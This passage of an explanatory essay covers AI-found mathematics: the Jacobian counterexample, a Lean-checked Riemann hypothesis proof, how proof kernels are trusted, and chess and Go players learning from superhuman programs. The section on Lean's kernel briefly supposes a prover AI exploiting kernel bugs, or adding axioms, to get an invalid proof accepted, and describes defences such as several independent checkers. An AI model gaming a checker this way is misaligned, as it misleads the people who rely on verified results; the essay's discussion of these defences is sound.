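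The inputs that meet this requirement form a curved four-dimensional space that no polynomial change of variables turns into ordinary space. So Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it by setting one coefficient of the cubic, ad + bc, to 1, and keeps the other three coefficients as the outputs. He then has to show that three freely chosen numbers can describe every input in the slice. If a is not zero, one can choose a, b and c freely and solve for d and e. If a is zero, the two requirements become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. The numbers a, y and z describe both cases if we write b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z, which makes d and e polynomials in a, y and z as well. Substituting these expressions into the cubic's other three coefficients gives Alpöge's map, apart from some rescaling.

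In these terms, the three points from the check are the three ways of splitting one cubic, s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2):

| Point (x, y, z) | Linear expression | Quadratic expression |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

A reader who has followed this far knows why the map merges points and why its determinant is never zero, which the earlier arithmetic did not show. The argument does not explain why, of the essentially three kinds of slice Tao could have taken, only one is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

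### Other explanations

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, asked the narrower question of why the formulas contain these particular terms. They start from a known symmetry. If x is multiplied by some number, y is divided by that number and z is divided by its square, each output is also multiplied or divided by a power of the number. For w, this allows only terms in which the power of x, minus the power of y, minus twice the power of z, equals 1. They also require that z never appears to a power higher than the first, and that each formula's highest-degree term contains x³z. For w that term is x³z itself, so no term can have a degree above 4. Only x, x²y and x³z, the three terms in w, meet all these conditions. The same reasoning gives the terms in u and v.

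The researchers took their conditions from the finished answer, and they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Still, someone who guessed the conditions in advance would have only 16 coefficients left to find. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was unimpressed by the discovery because, he said, there are a lot of polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. Tao's count makes it unlikely that Fable tried polynomials of degree 7 indiscriminately. But a search limited to the right kind of polynomial could have been quite small, though choosing the limits would have taken some insight.

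van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how a person might have chosen them. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how anyone could have found the example without AI. A former student, Stefan Maubach, gave him a clue by pointing out that w is an unusual polynomial for such a map. It factors into x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which no output of a map with a polynomial inverse can do. Van den Essen therefore began with a similar polynomial, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two others to go with it, making the simplest choice at every step. He made both of them linear in z, for instance, and then required the z² and z parts of the determinant to vanish. In the end one unknown number was left, and the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0 fixed it at −2/3. The resulting map is Alpöge's with the variables and outputs rescaled.

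The algebra is elementary, so a person could probably have found the counterexample decades ago. But van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed and roughly what it looked like. He writes that he was looking at Alpöge's example when he wondered whether x + x²y + x³z could be part of a counterexample.

Mathematicians have also used the explanations to find new examples. David Speyer described the map using the tangent lines to a curve. From a point outside a parabola one can draw two tangents, and from a typical point near the curve behind Alpöge's map one can draw three, one for each of the three inputs with the same output. Gao extended this idea to more variables, with Fable's help on the proofs, and built counterexamples that are not just Alpöge's map with extra variables added.

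Buzzard described understanding to Roytburg as making an idea "fit in your brain", after which a person can rebuild the result from it. This resembles the reproduction requirement, but it allows the idea to come from somebody else. Tao's readers can regenerate most of the map in this sense, though neither they nor Tao discovered it. Even before Tao's post, people who could not have found the formulas could state them exactly and be certain that they disproved the conjecture. These people lacked an explanation, but mathematicians supplied most of one within days.

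## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine before anyone understood it

A patient person can check the Jacobian counterexample with pen and paper. In November 2026 the same mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can check by hand, because it is about 17 million lines of computer code. Programs checked it within a day. Two weeks later, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but still could not fully explain why.

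### The hypothesis and the primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. For one million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is always less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) once x reaches 2,657. For one million this limit is about 550. Nobody has counted the primes below 10⁴⁰, but if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for that number is accurate to about 17 significant digits.

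Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … For ordinary numbers, this sum is finite only when s is larger than 1, but the function extends naturally to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the "real part". The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2.

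Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate of the primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. The wave grows roughly like x^0.5 if the real part is 0.5, and would grow roughly like x^0.7 if it were 0.7. At x = 10¹², x^0.5 is one million and x^0.7 is about 250 million, so a single zero in the wrong place would eventually make the estimate much worse.

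Many other theorems, like Schoenfeld's, begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They now hold without the "if", and people can use them without reading any of the proof.

### A precedent from 1976

Mathematicians had relied on a computer for a famous proof before. According to the four color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same color. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth color and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that it can't contain any of them, because a four-coloring of a smaller map would always lead to a four-coloring of the whole. The computation was too long for anyone to repeat by hand.

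The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts his argument that accepting it let an empirical element into mathematics. People would believe the theorem partly because of a program's output, much as they believe the result of an experiment. Haken was less troubled, and according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), he told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

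One worry was that the program might contain a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that Coq, a proof assistant, could check, so people no longer had to trust code written specially for this theorem. Thomas Hales took a similar approach to the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. After spending years on his 1998 proof, referees said they were only "99% certain" of it, so he started a project to formalize it, and the project finished in 2014.

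In both cases people had devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. Gamburd argues that the computer's part in the four color proof was tedious rather than deep, and that the real change comes when nobody understands why a theorem is true. The Riemann proof came much closer to that point.

### What the kernel checks

Proof assistants such as Lean use a small program called the kernel to check every finished proof. The rest of Lean helps people or AI systems write proofs, so mistakes in it do little harm.

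Suppose that Lean's library contains the theorem that the square of an even number is even. A proof that 6² is even then consists of the theorem, the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel checks that the theorem applies to numbers, that 6 is a number, and that the last item is a proof that 6 is even. A long proof is made of a great many steps like this one, which lead back to a few axioms. A person could check any one of them. The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why anyone thought of it.

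The kernel can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the kernel, and links to reports on bugs from August 2026. An AI system that could not find a proof might exploit such a bug to get an invalid proof accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

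The main defense against a bug in a checker is to run several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how these checkers work, describes writing one as feasible for "citizen scientists", though not in an afternoon. So a person who could never follow the Riemann proof could still write a program that checks it.

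A newer defense is a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. A skeptic might not want to rely on con-leche alone to check a proof that Claude also helped write, but other checkers accepted the Riemann proof too.

### The two weeks after the release

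On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. Together they prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He had worked with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The note did not contain the proof. Fukui reports that Alpöge left it out because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

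A person reading one line of the archive per minute, eight hours a day, would need 99 years to finish. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead compiled it and ran several checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results as of that evening. One independent checker had accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche had accepted it in just over three. The list also shows that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an obvious way to cheat by assuming the conclusion as an extra axiom.

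Even these results needed some interpretation. Older versions of con-leche and another checker had stopped without accepting the proof. Sutherland explains that they did not support one kind of definition the proof uses, and had not found an error. He ran his checks with Anthropic's coding tool, as did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also found no errors. Both published what others need to repeat the checks without that tool.

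On November 21, with no journal or referee involved, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions dozens of people who had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

Alpöge joked that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later put the real figure at about 60,000 and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Two days later, on November 25, Luke Sernau posted a shorter rewrite that he had produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original's length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,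 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it the next day. The reader who needed 99 years for the original would finish this version in about eight months.

### Four questions about a checked proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard had explained on his blog, Xena, what people should ask when somebody announces that Lean has checked a proof. The four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) are, in short:

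1. Does the formal statement match the mathematical claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

The last three are mostly work for computers, though they sometimes require a large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

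Volunteers put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. This check was needed because a huge archive could contain a valid proof of something else. The checkers then worked on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Answering the first question requires someone who can read both the mathematics and the code. Buzzard's example is Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could translate this into Lean using "natural numbers" for "positive whole numbers". The resulting statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as meaningful.

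People would soon notice the mistake in that example, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check but establish less than people thought.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is one line of code. In words, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "n + 1" is there because the natural numbers start at 0, so n = 0 gives −2, n = 1 gives −4, and so on.

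The reason for excluding s = 1 is less obvious. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement did not exclude 1. If the value there had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The mathematicians Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, not 0, but the current version excludes 1 anyway.

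Before Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had to write the hypothesis in Lean. They did this long before Alpöge's proof existed and had no stake in it. This makes it much easier to trust that the formal statement matches the real one than if Alpöge or Claude had written it.

Other results are harder to vouch for. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them generated by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

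OpenAI published about 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

### Where the explanation stops

The outline of the Riemann proof is easier to follow than its length suggests. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three stages.

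The first and hardest is an upper limit on certain sums over primes minus their expected values. The limit is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds throughout the range from Y to Y^1.5, for values of Y as large as one likes. If Y is 10,000, the range ends at one million.

The second stage shows that a zero with a real part larger than 1/2 would break this limit. Roughly as explained earlier, such a zero creates a wave that grows faster than √x, and the wave would show over a long enough range. The third stage uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. If there is a zero with real part 0.3, there must be another with real part 0.7. Ruling out zeros with real parts above 1/2 therefore also rules out those with real parts below 1/2, except the zeros at −2, −4 and so on.

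A mathematician who has followed the argument this far can explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true if the upper limit holds. The proof of the limit itself uses long chains of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. For sums up to x, the chain has about √x links, or about 1,000 when x is one million. Claude suggested this length, which Alpöge found astonishing.

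The first written accounts all left this part out. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with three AI systems, reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation, but the abstract emphasizes that the paper does not derive the key arithmetic bound.

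Lean has checked the steps that the guides omit, so these gaps cast no doubt on the theorem, but they do show how far people had got in explaining it. McBurnett reports that Buzzard told The Register four days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Many mathematicians want to find out. Within days of the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read. Hundreds crowded into a lecture theater in Cambridge on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

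### The proof that experts unpacked

Six weeks before Alpöge's release, people had more success with a related AI proof. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis among several hundred other results. This weaker hypothesis is that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x would grow roughly like x^0.9 at worst. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

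Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by October 19. That took them at most 13 days, while Holtz's paper still lacked the key step of the full proof 12 days after its release. So having longer to study the weaker result does not fully explain the difference.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's system found "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts. It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered, and both worked on understanding it. They already knew why those techniques work, so they mainly had to learn how the proof combines them.

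The full proof also uses published results, but they come from several branches of number theory, and few people know all of these branches. Even Alpöge, who had guided Claude toward the proof, was outside his expertise in the last part. There were no specialists in the proof's most striking idea, the very long chain of theta lifts, because nobody had used one before.

Length is probably a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Sernau's rewrite removed more than 99% of the lines in five days, but the explanation did not follow immediately. A shorter file gives people less to search, but they may still not know which of its thousands of steps contain the idea.

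Alpöge published only Lean code, so his readers first had to turn it back into mathematics. OpenAI, by contrast, published its results as papers, with Lean code for fewer than half of them.

Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences was decisive. Familiarity fits both cases best, and it would also explain the quick progress on the Jacobian counterexample, which Tao and others could describe in terms of cubics and tangent lines.

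### AI proofs of Euclid's theorems

AI proofs in general may also be harder to read because of how developers train provers. Gamburd points out that the training is based on whether a checker accepts the proof, and the checker does not measure whether a person could follow it.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic differences between AI and human proofs of well-known mathematics. They had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing Euclid's proofs. For each proposition, a model could use only the definitions, the axioms and earlier propositions, and it had to list the ones it used. The researchers compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation.

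The similarity between two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number of distinct citations in the two combined. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two out of four, or 0.5. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another, but about 0.37 with Euclid. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

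Where Euclid cited a later theorem that already contained an argument, the models tended to build that argument from the foundations. This can make a proof harder to take in, even if every step is simple, because readers have to notice for themselves that the steps add up to a theorem they know, such as the Pythagorean theorem. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for Heath's text.

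Of the Claude Opus proofs, 68% followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were, 27% used a different argument, and 5% had exactly Euclid's citations. Some of the extra citations are probably due to the instruction to list everything used, since Euclid often left axioms unmentioned.

The study also compares the models with only one human author, Euclid. Two mathematicians writing independently might agree no more than Claude agreed with Euclid, and then 0.37 would be little evidence about AI in particular. Results also varied between models, with Claude Fable 5.1 taking a different route from Euclid in 7% of its proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 35%.

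Claude Opus departed from Euclid's route in about 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs, but in 69% of those with the longest. If this pattern holds beyond Euclid, AI proofs will differ most from what people would have written on the problems where people most need help, such as the Riemann hypothesis. But Li and colleagues measured citations and did not test whether people found the AI proofs harder to understand.

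### Does a proof need someone who understands it?

Tao (2026) had warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, his August 2026 essay based on a lecture he gave in July, describes solving a problem as five successive stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory of the field. Only the first was ever an explicit goal, because the others usually followed. Someone who had found a proof could normally explain it, and others then taught, simplified and used it.

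AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the later ones. The Riemann proof went through both in public within about a day, but the third had barely begun two weeks later. Tao fears that proofs will pile up before each of the slower stages, and he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining.

He doubts that AI can simply write the explanations. Current systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Alpöge gave the example of the first theorem in Claude's written version, which opened by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Tao worries that even a perfectly smooth text would hide which steps are hard. When people write up a proof, an unusually careful passage or an apology often marks where they struggled, and readers learn to slow down there.

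Tao proposes that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". His standard concerns what mathematicians should count as finished work, and he does not deny that such a proof shows the theorem to be true. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it, although Alpöge said he intended to learn the argument and write it up properly.

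The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to change what counts as a proof. They argue that mathematicians prize proofs because each reader can, in principle, go through one alone and so have a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. For this to work, the proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas. On this view, the Lean code establishes something but does not serve this purpose.

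The argument is stronger for explaining a theorem than for accepting it. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and run the checkers without taking the word of Alpöge or Anthropic, though they have to trust the checkers and their own computer. Is that closer to trusting a colleague or to using a calculator? Tymoczko raised much the same question about the four color theorem.

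Duede had answered it in earlier work with Kevin Davey, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They disagree with Tymoczko and argue that Appel and Haken knew the four color theorem through reasoning, not through an experiment, because their program only automated a kind of reasoning that people do themselves. Nobody can tell whether a neural network reasons in that way, so its bare assertion that a theorem is true does not give people such knowledge. But if a proof checker that automates human ways of checking accepts the network's proof, people can know the theorem through reasoning, even if the proof is too long for any of them to survey.

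The Riemann proof fits this description closely. How Claude came up with the chain of theta lifts may remain opaque, but the kernel works through steps like the one about 6². The two papers Duede co-wrote are also compatible, because people can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true from a proof that doesn't give them what they most want from one.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works with AI and Lean and describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, is more optimistic. He thinks the truth is settled and understanding can follow. He contrasts the case with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, another problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians reported a serious gap in that proof in 2018, and although a journal published it in 2021, the field has not accepted it. Experts read Mochizuki's proof and still disagreed about it, while the Riemann proof left little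 to disagree about even though nobody had read it in full.

Fukui calls what remains an "understanding debt". Mathematicians can apply Schoenfeld's bound to the primes below 10⁴⁰ without understanding the proof. But to use chains of theta lifts on another problem, they have to know why the chains work on this one, because, Fukui writes, methods spread only through people who understand them.

This last step is open to doubt. Claude may be able to use the method on another problem before any person understands the method, just as it helped rewrite the whole proof in five days. People would then have a second theorem that they could state, trust and apply but not yet explain.

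## Chess: teaching grandmasters ideas found by a machine

Nobody knows yet whether mathematicians will learn to use the Riemann proof's chains of theta lifts on other problems, but researchers have tested a similar question on a small scale in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero, showed grandmasters examples of them, and then looked at how the grandmasters played in new positions.

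AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, so it probably uses ideas worth learning. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it learned by playing against itself. It had to rediscover any human idea it uses, and it may have found others that people missed. Researchers can easily test whether a player has grasped an idea by showing them a new position where it applies and checking whether they pick AlphaZero's move.

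This score measures agreement with AlphaZero. Nobody can prove that AlphaZero's move in a complicated position is best, the way one can prove that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The reason to treat the move as correct is AlphaZero's playing strength, which is the kind of evidence Durán and Formanek accept for opaque computations.

### Finding an idea inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and the search uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. As the network processes a position, each of its neurons takes a value. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these values, which amounts to a list of weights, one per neuron. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

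To find concepts that nobody has named, they compared the continuations AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had also explored. They looked for weights that give the preferred continuations higher scores, while keeping the weights small and as many as possible at zero. Suppose the network had only three neurons:

| | Values for the preferred continuation | Values for the worse continuation |
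|---|---|---|
| Position A | 5, 2, 7 | 3, 2, 9 |
| Position B | 6, 1, 4 | 4, 3, 1 |

The weights 1, 0, 0 work, giving 5 against 3 in position A and 6 against 4 in position B. The weights 2, 0, 1 also work (17 against 15, and 16 against 9), but they use two neurons where one is enough. The real network has thousands of neurons. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, compares searching it for new knowledge to looking for a needle in a haystack.

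With so many neurons, some weights will fit a set of examples by chance. A direction found this way may therefore correspond to no idea, or to one that club players already know.

### Choosing what to teach

The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, which usually chose different moves in positions where the concept mattered. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They dropped 97.6% of the candidate concepts because the student did not learn to choose the stronger version's moves.

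They then looked for concepts that were new to people. They recorded the network's activity on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and extracted the main patterns in each set. A concept counted as new if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would be left.

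A concept could count as "new" even if a few masters had played such moves for the same reasons, as long as it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. No one had to be able to say what the concept was.

For each remaining concept, the researchers made puzzles from positions in which AlphaZero's preferred continuation scored especially high on that concept. A student who sees several of these puzzles can try to work out what they have in common, much as a child learns what "dog" means from examples.

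### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion the year after the paper appeared. Almost no human can teach players at this level, so any improvement is more likely to come from the machine.

The experiment had three phases. The grandmasters first chose moves in puzzles, which gave a baseline. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would play. AlphaZero cannot explain its moves in words, so the players had to infer the idea from the moves themselves. Finally, they chose moves in new puzzles built on the same concepts. Each player worked through 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, or 36 to 48 in all.

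All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying than before, though some improved much more than others. With so few puzzles, one extra right answer raises a player's score by six to eight percentage points, so the size of any one player's gain means little.

The players found many of the ideas clever but said some of the moves looked unnatural. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero relies less than people do on general rules about what matters in a position, such as the value of each piece. If so, a grandmaster who learns from it may be learning when to set a familiar rule aside, which is easier than learning an entirely foreign idea.

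### What the improvement could mean

The improvement of all four players suggests that studying helped, but it is far from conclusive because it could have happened by chance. If studying had no effect and no player could get the same score twice, each player would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and all four would improve one time in sixteen.

The study also had no control group. By the last phase the grandmasters had seen many of AlphaZero's answers and may have noticed that the right move was often one they would normally reject. A player who became more willing to choose odd-looking moves could score better without learning any particular concept. The last set of puzzles may also have been easier. A control group of grandmasters could have spent the middle phase on AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. If they had improved as much, the concepts would not have explained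 the improvement.

The experiment suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it cannot show what share they could learn, because the researchers had already filtered out nearly everything that another network could not learn from examples. Some of the discarded directions were probably accidents. Others may have been real ideas that take thousands of examples to learn, or that make sense only together with other ideas.

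Work on another network suggests that the share could be small. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the center, in the activity of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Their accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may therefore be harder to explain in familiar chess terms, although they could still contain human concepts in a form the method misses, and people might be able to learn ideas that differ from the human ones.

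Even a perfect score would show only that the grandmasters could use an idea in new cases. Hills's account of understanding also requires that they be able to explain it. A grandmaster might choose the right moves but give reasons unrelated to what the network detects.

### How Go players changed

The AlphaZero study lasted a few sessions, whereas professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for almost a decade. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and strong programs became publicly available the next year.

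*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move lost three points and scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

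The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, these new moves came earlier in the game, and their quality improved more than that of other moves. The table shows average move quality relative to other moves played before superhuman AI, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
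|---|---|---|
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 points |

So departing from tradition used to cost players about 0.6 points on average, and now costs about 0.1.

A gain of 0.6 percentage points is small for one move, but the study covers the first 60 moves of each game, about 30 per player. If the gains simply added up, they would come to about 18 percentage points, which is a lot between evenly matched players. The practical benefit is probably smaller, because KataGo's percentages are based on much stronger play for the rest of the game, and people often lose a small lead. TuesdayBornWhale, a blogger and competitive Go player, thinks these data show that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025).

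Programs also may not explain all of the change in how professionals play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one area affects several others. By this measure, professionals' games have become more entangled and closer to those of strong programs. The increase sped up after AlphaGo, but it began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. The study also found that people make more mistakes as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as programs do.

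### Understanding or memory?

Professionals could have improved by memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They left out every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- Quality also rose later in the opening, up to about move 50, although 99% of games have left all earlier sequences behind by move 21.
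- Players responded better than before when an opponent departed from KataGo's best moves.
- New moves came earlier even among those that differed from KataGo's choice.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, as if they had come before 2016, barely changed the rise in novelty.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorized long sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorizing smaller pieces. A player may know a corner sequence from study even when the whole-board position has never occurred before. A player may also have memorized a program's second choice, or the first choice of a program other than KataGo, and either would count as a departure from the AI's move.

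Corner play in professional Go changed in a way that looks like copying. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before a strong program was released in February 2017, but it soon made up 18.7% of all corner sequences. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. The chance that two corner sequences picked at random from the same year would match rose from about 1 in 200 before the release to about 1 in 20 afterward.

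This narrowing may not have lasted. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied more than four centuries of professional games and found that AI disrupted the diversity of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Both findings may be right, because the two studies measured different things and Choi and colleagues' data stop in 2021.

The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common corner sequences accounted for 66.8% of the corner sequences played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs do not explain their moves, only very skilled players can work out why a new sequence is good and how to continue after it. This is plausible, but top players may also spend more time memorizing. The same study found that professionals now play these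 sequences faster and save their time for later in the game, as one would expect if they were recalling the moves rather than working them out.

In February 2026, Michelle Kim reported in *MIT Technology Review* that even top players do not understand all of AI's moves. One said "it seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension", according to excerpts in towforce (2026), in *Article*. Lee Sedol, who has retired, complained that copying moves from an answer key is not art.

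In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo without AI suggestions to consult. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, says that he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5% of his moves match AI's suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. He lost the first game, in which the third move surprised him so much that, he said, everything he had prepared was gone. Lantz's *go lives* recounts that he won the other two.

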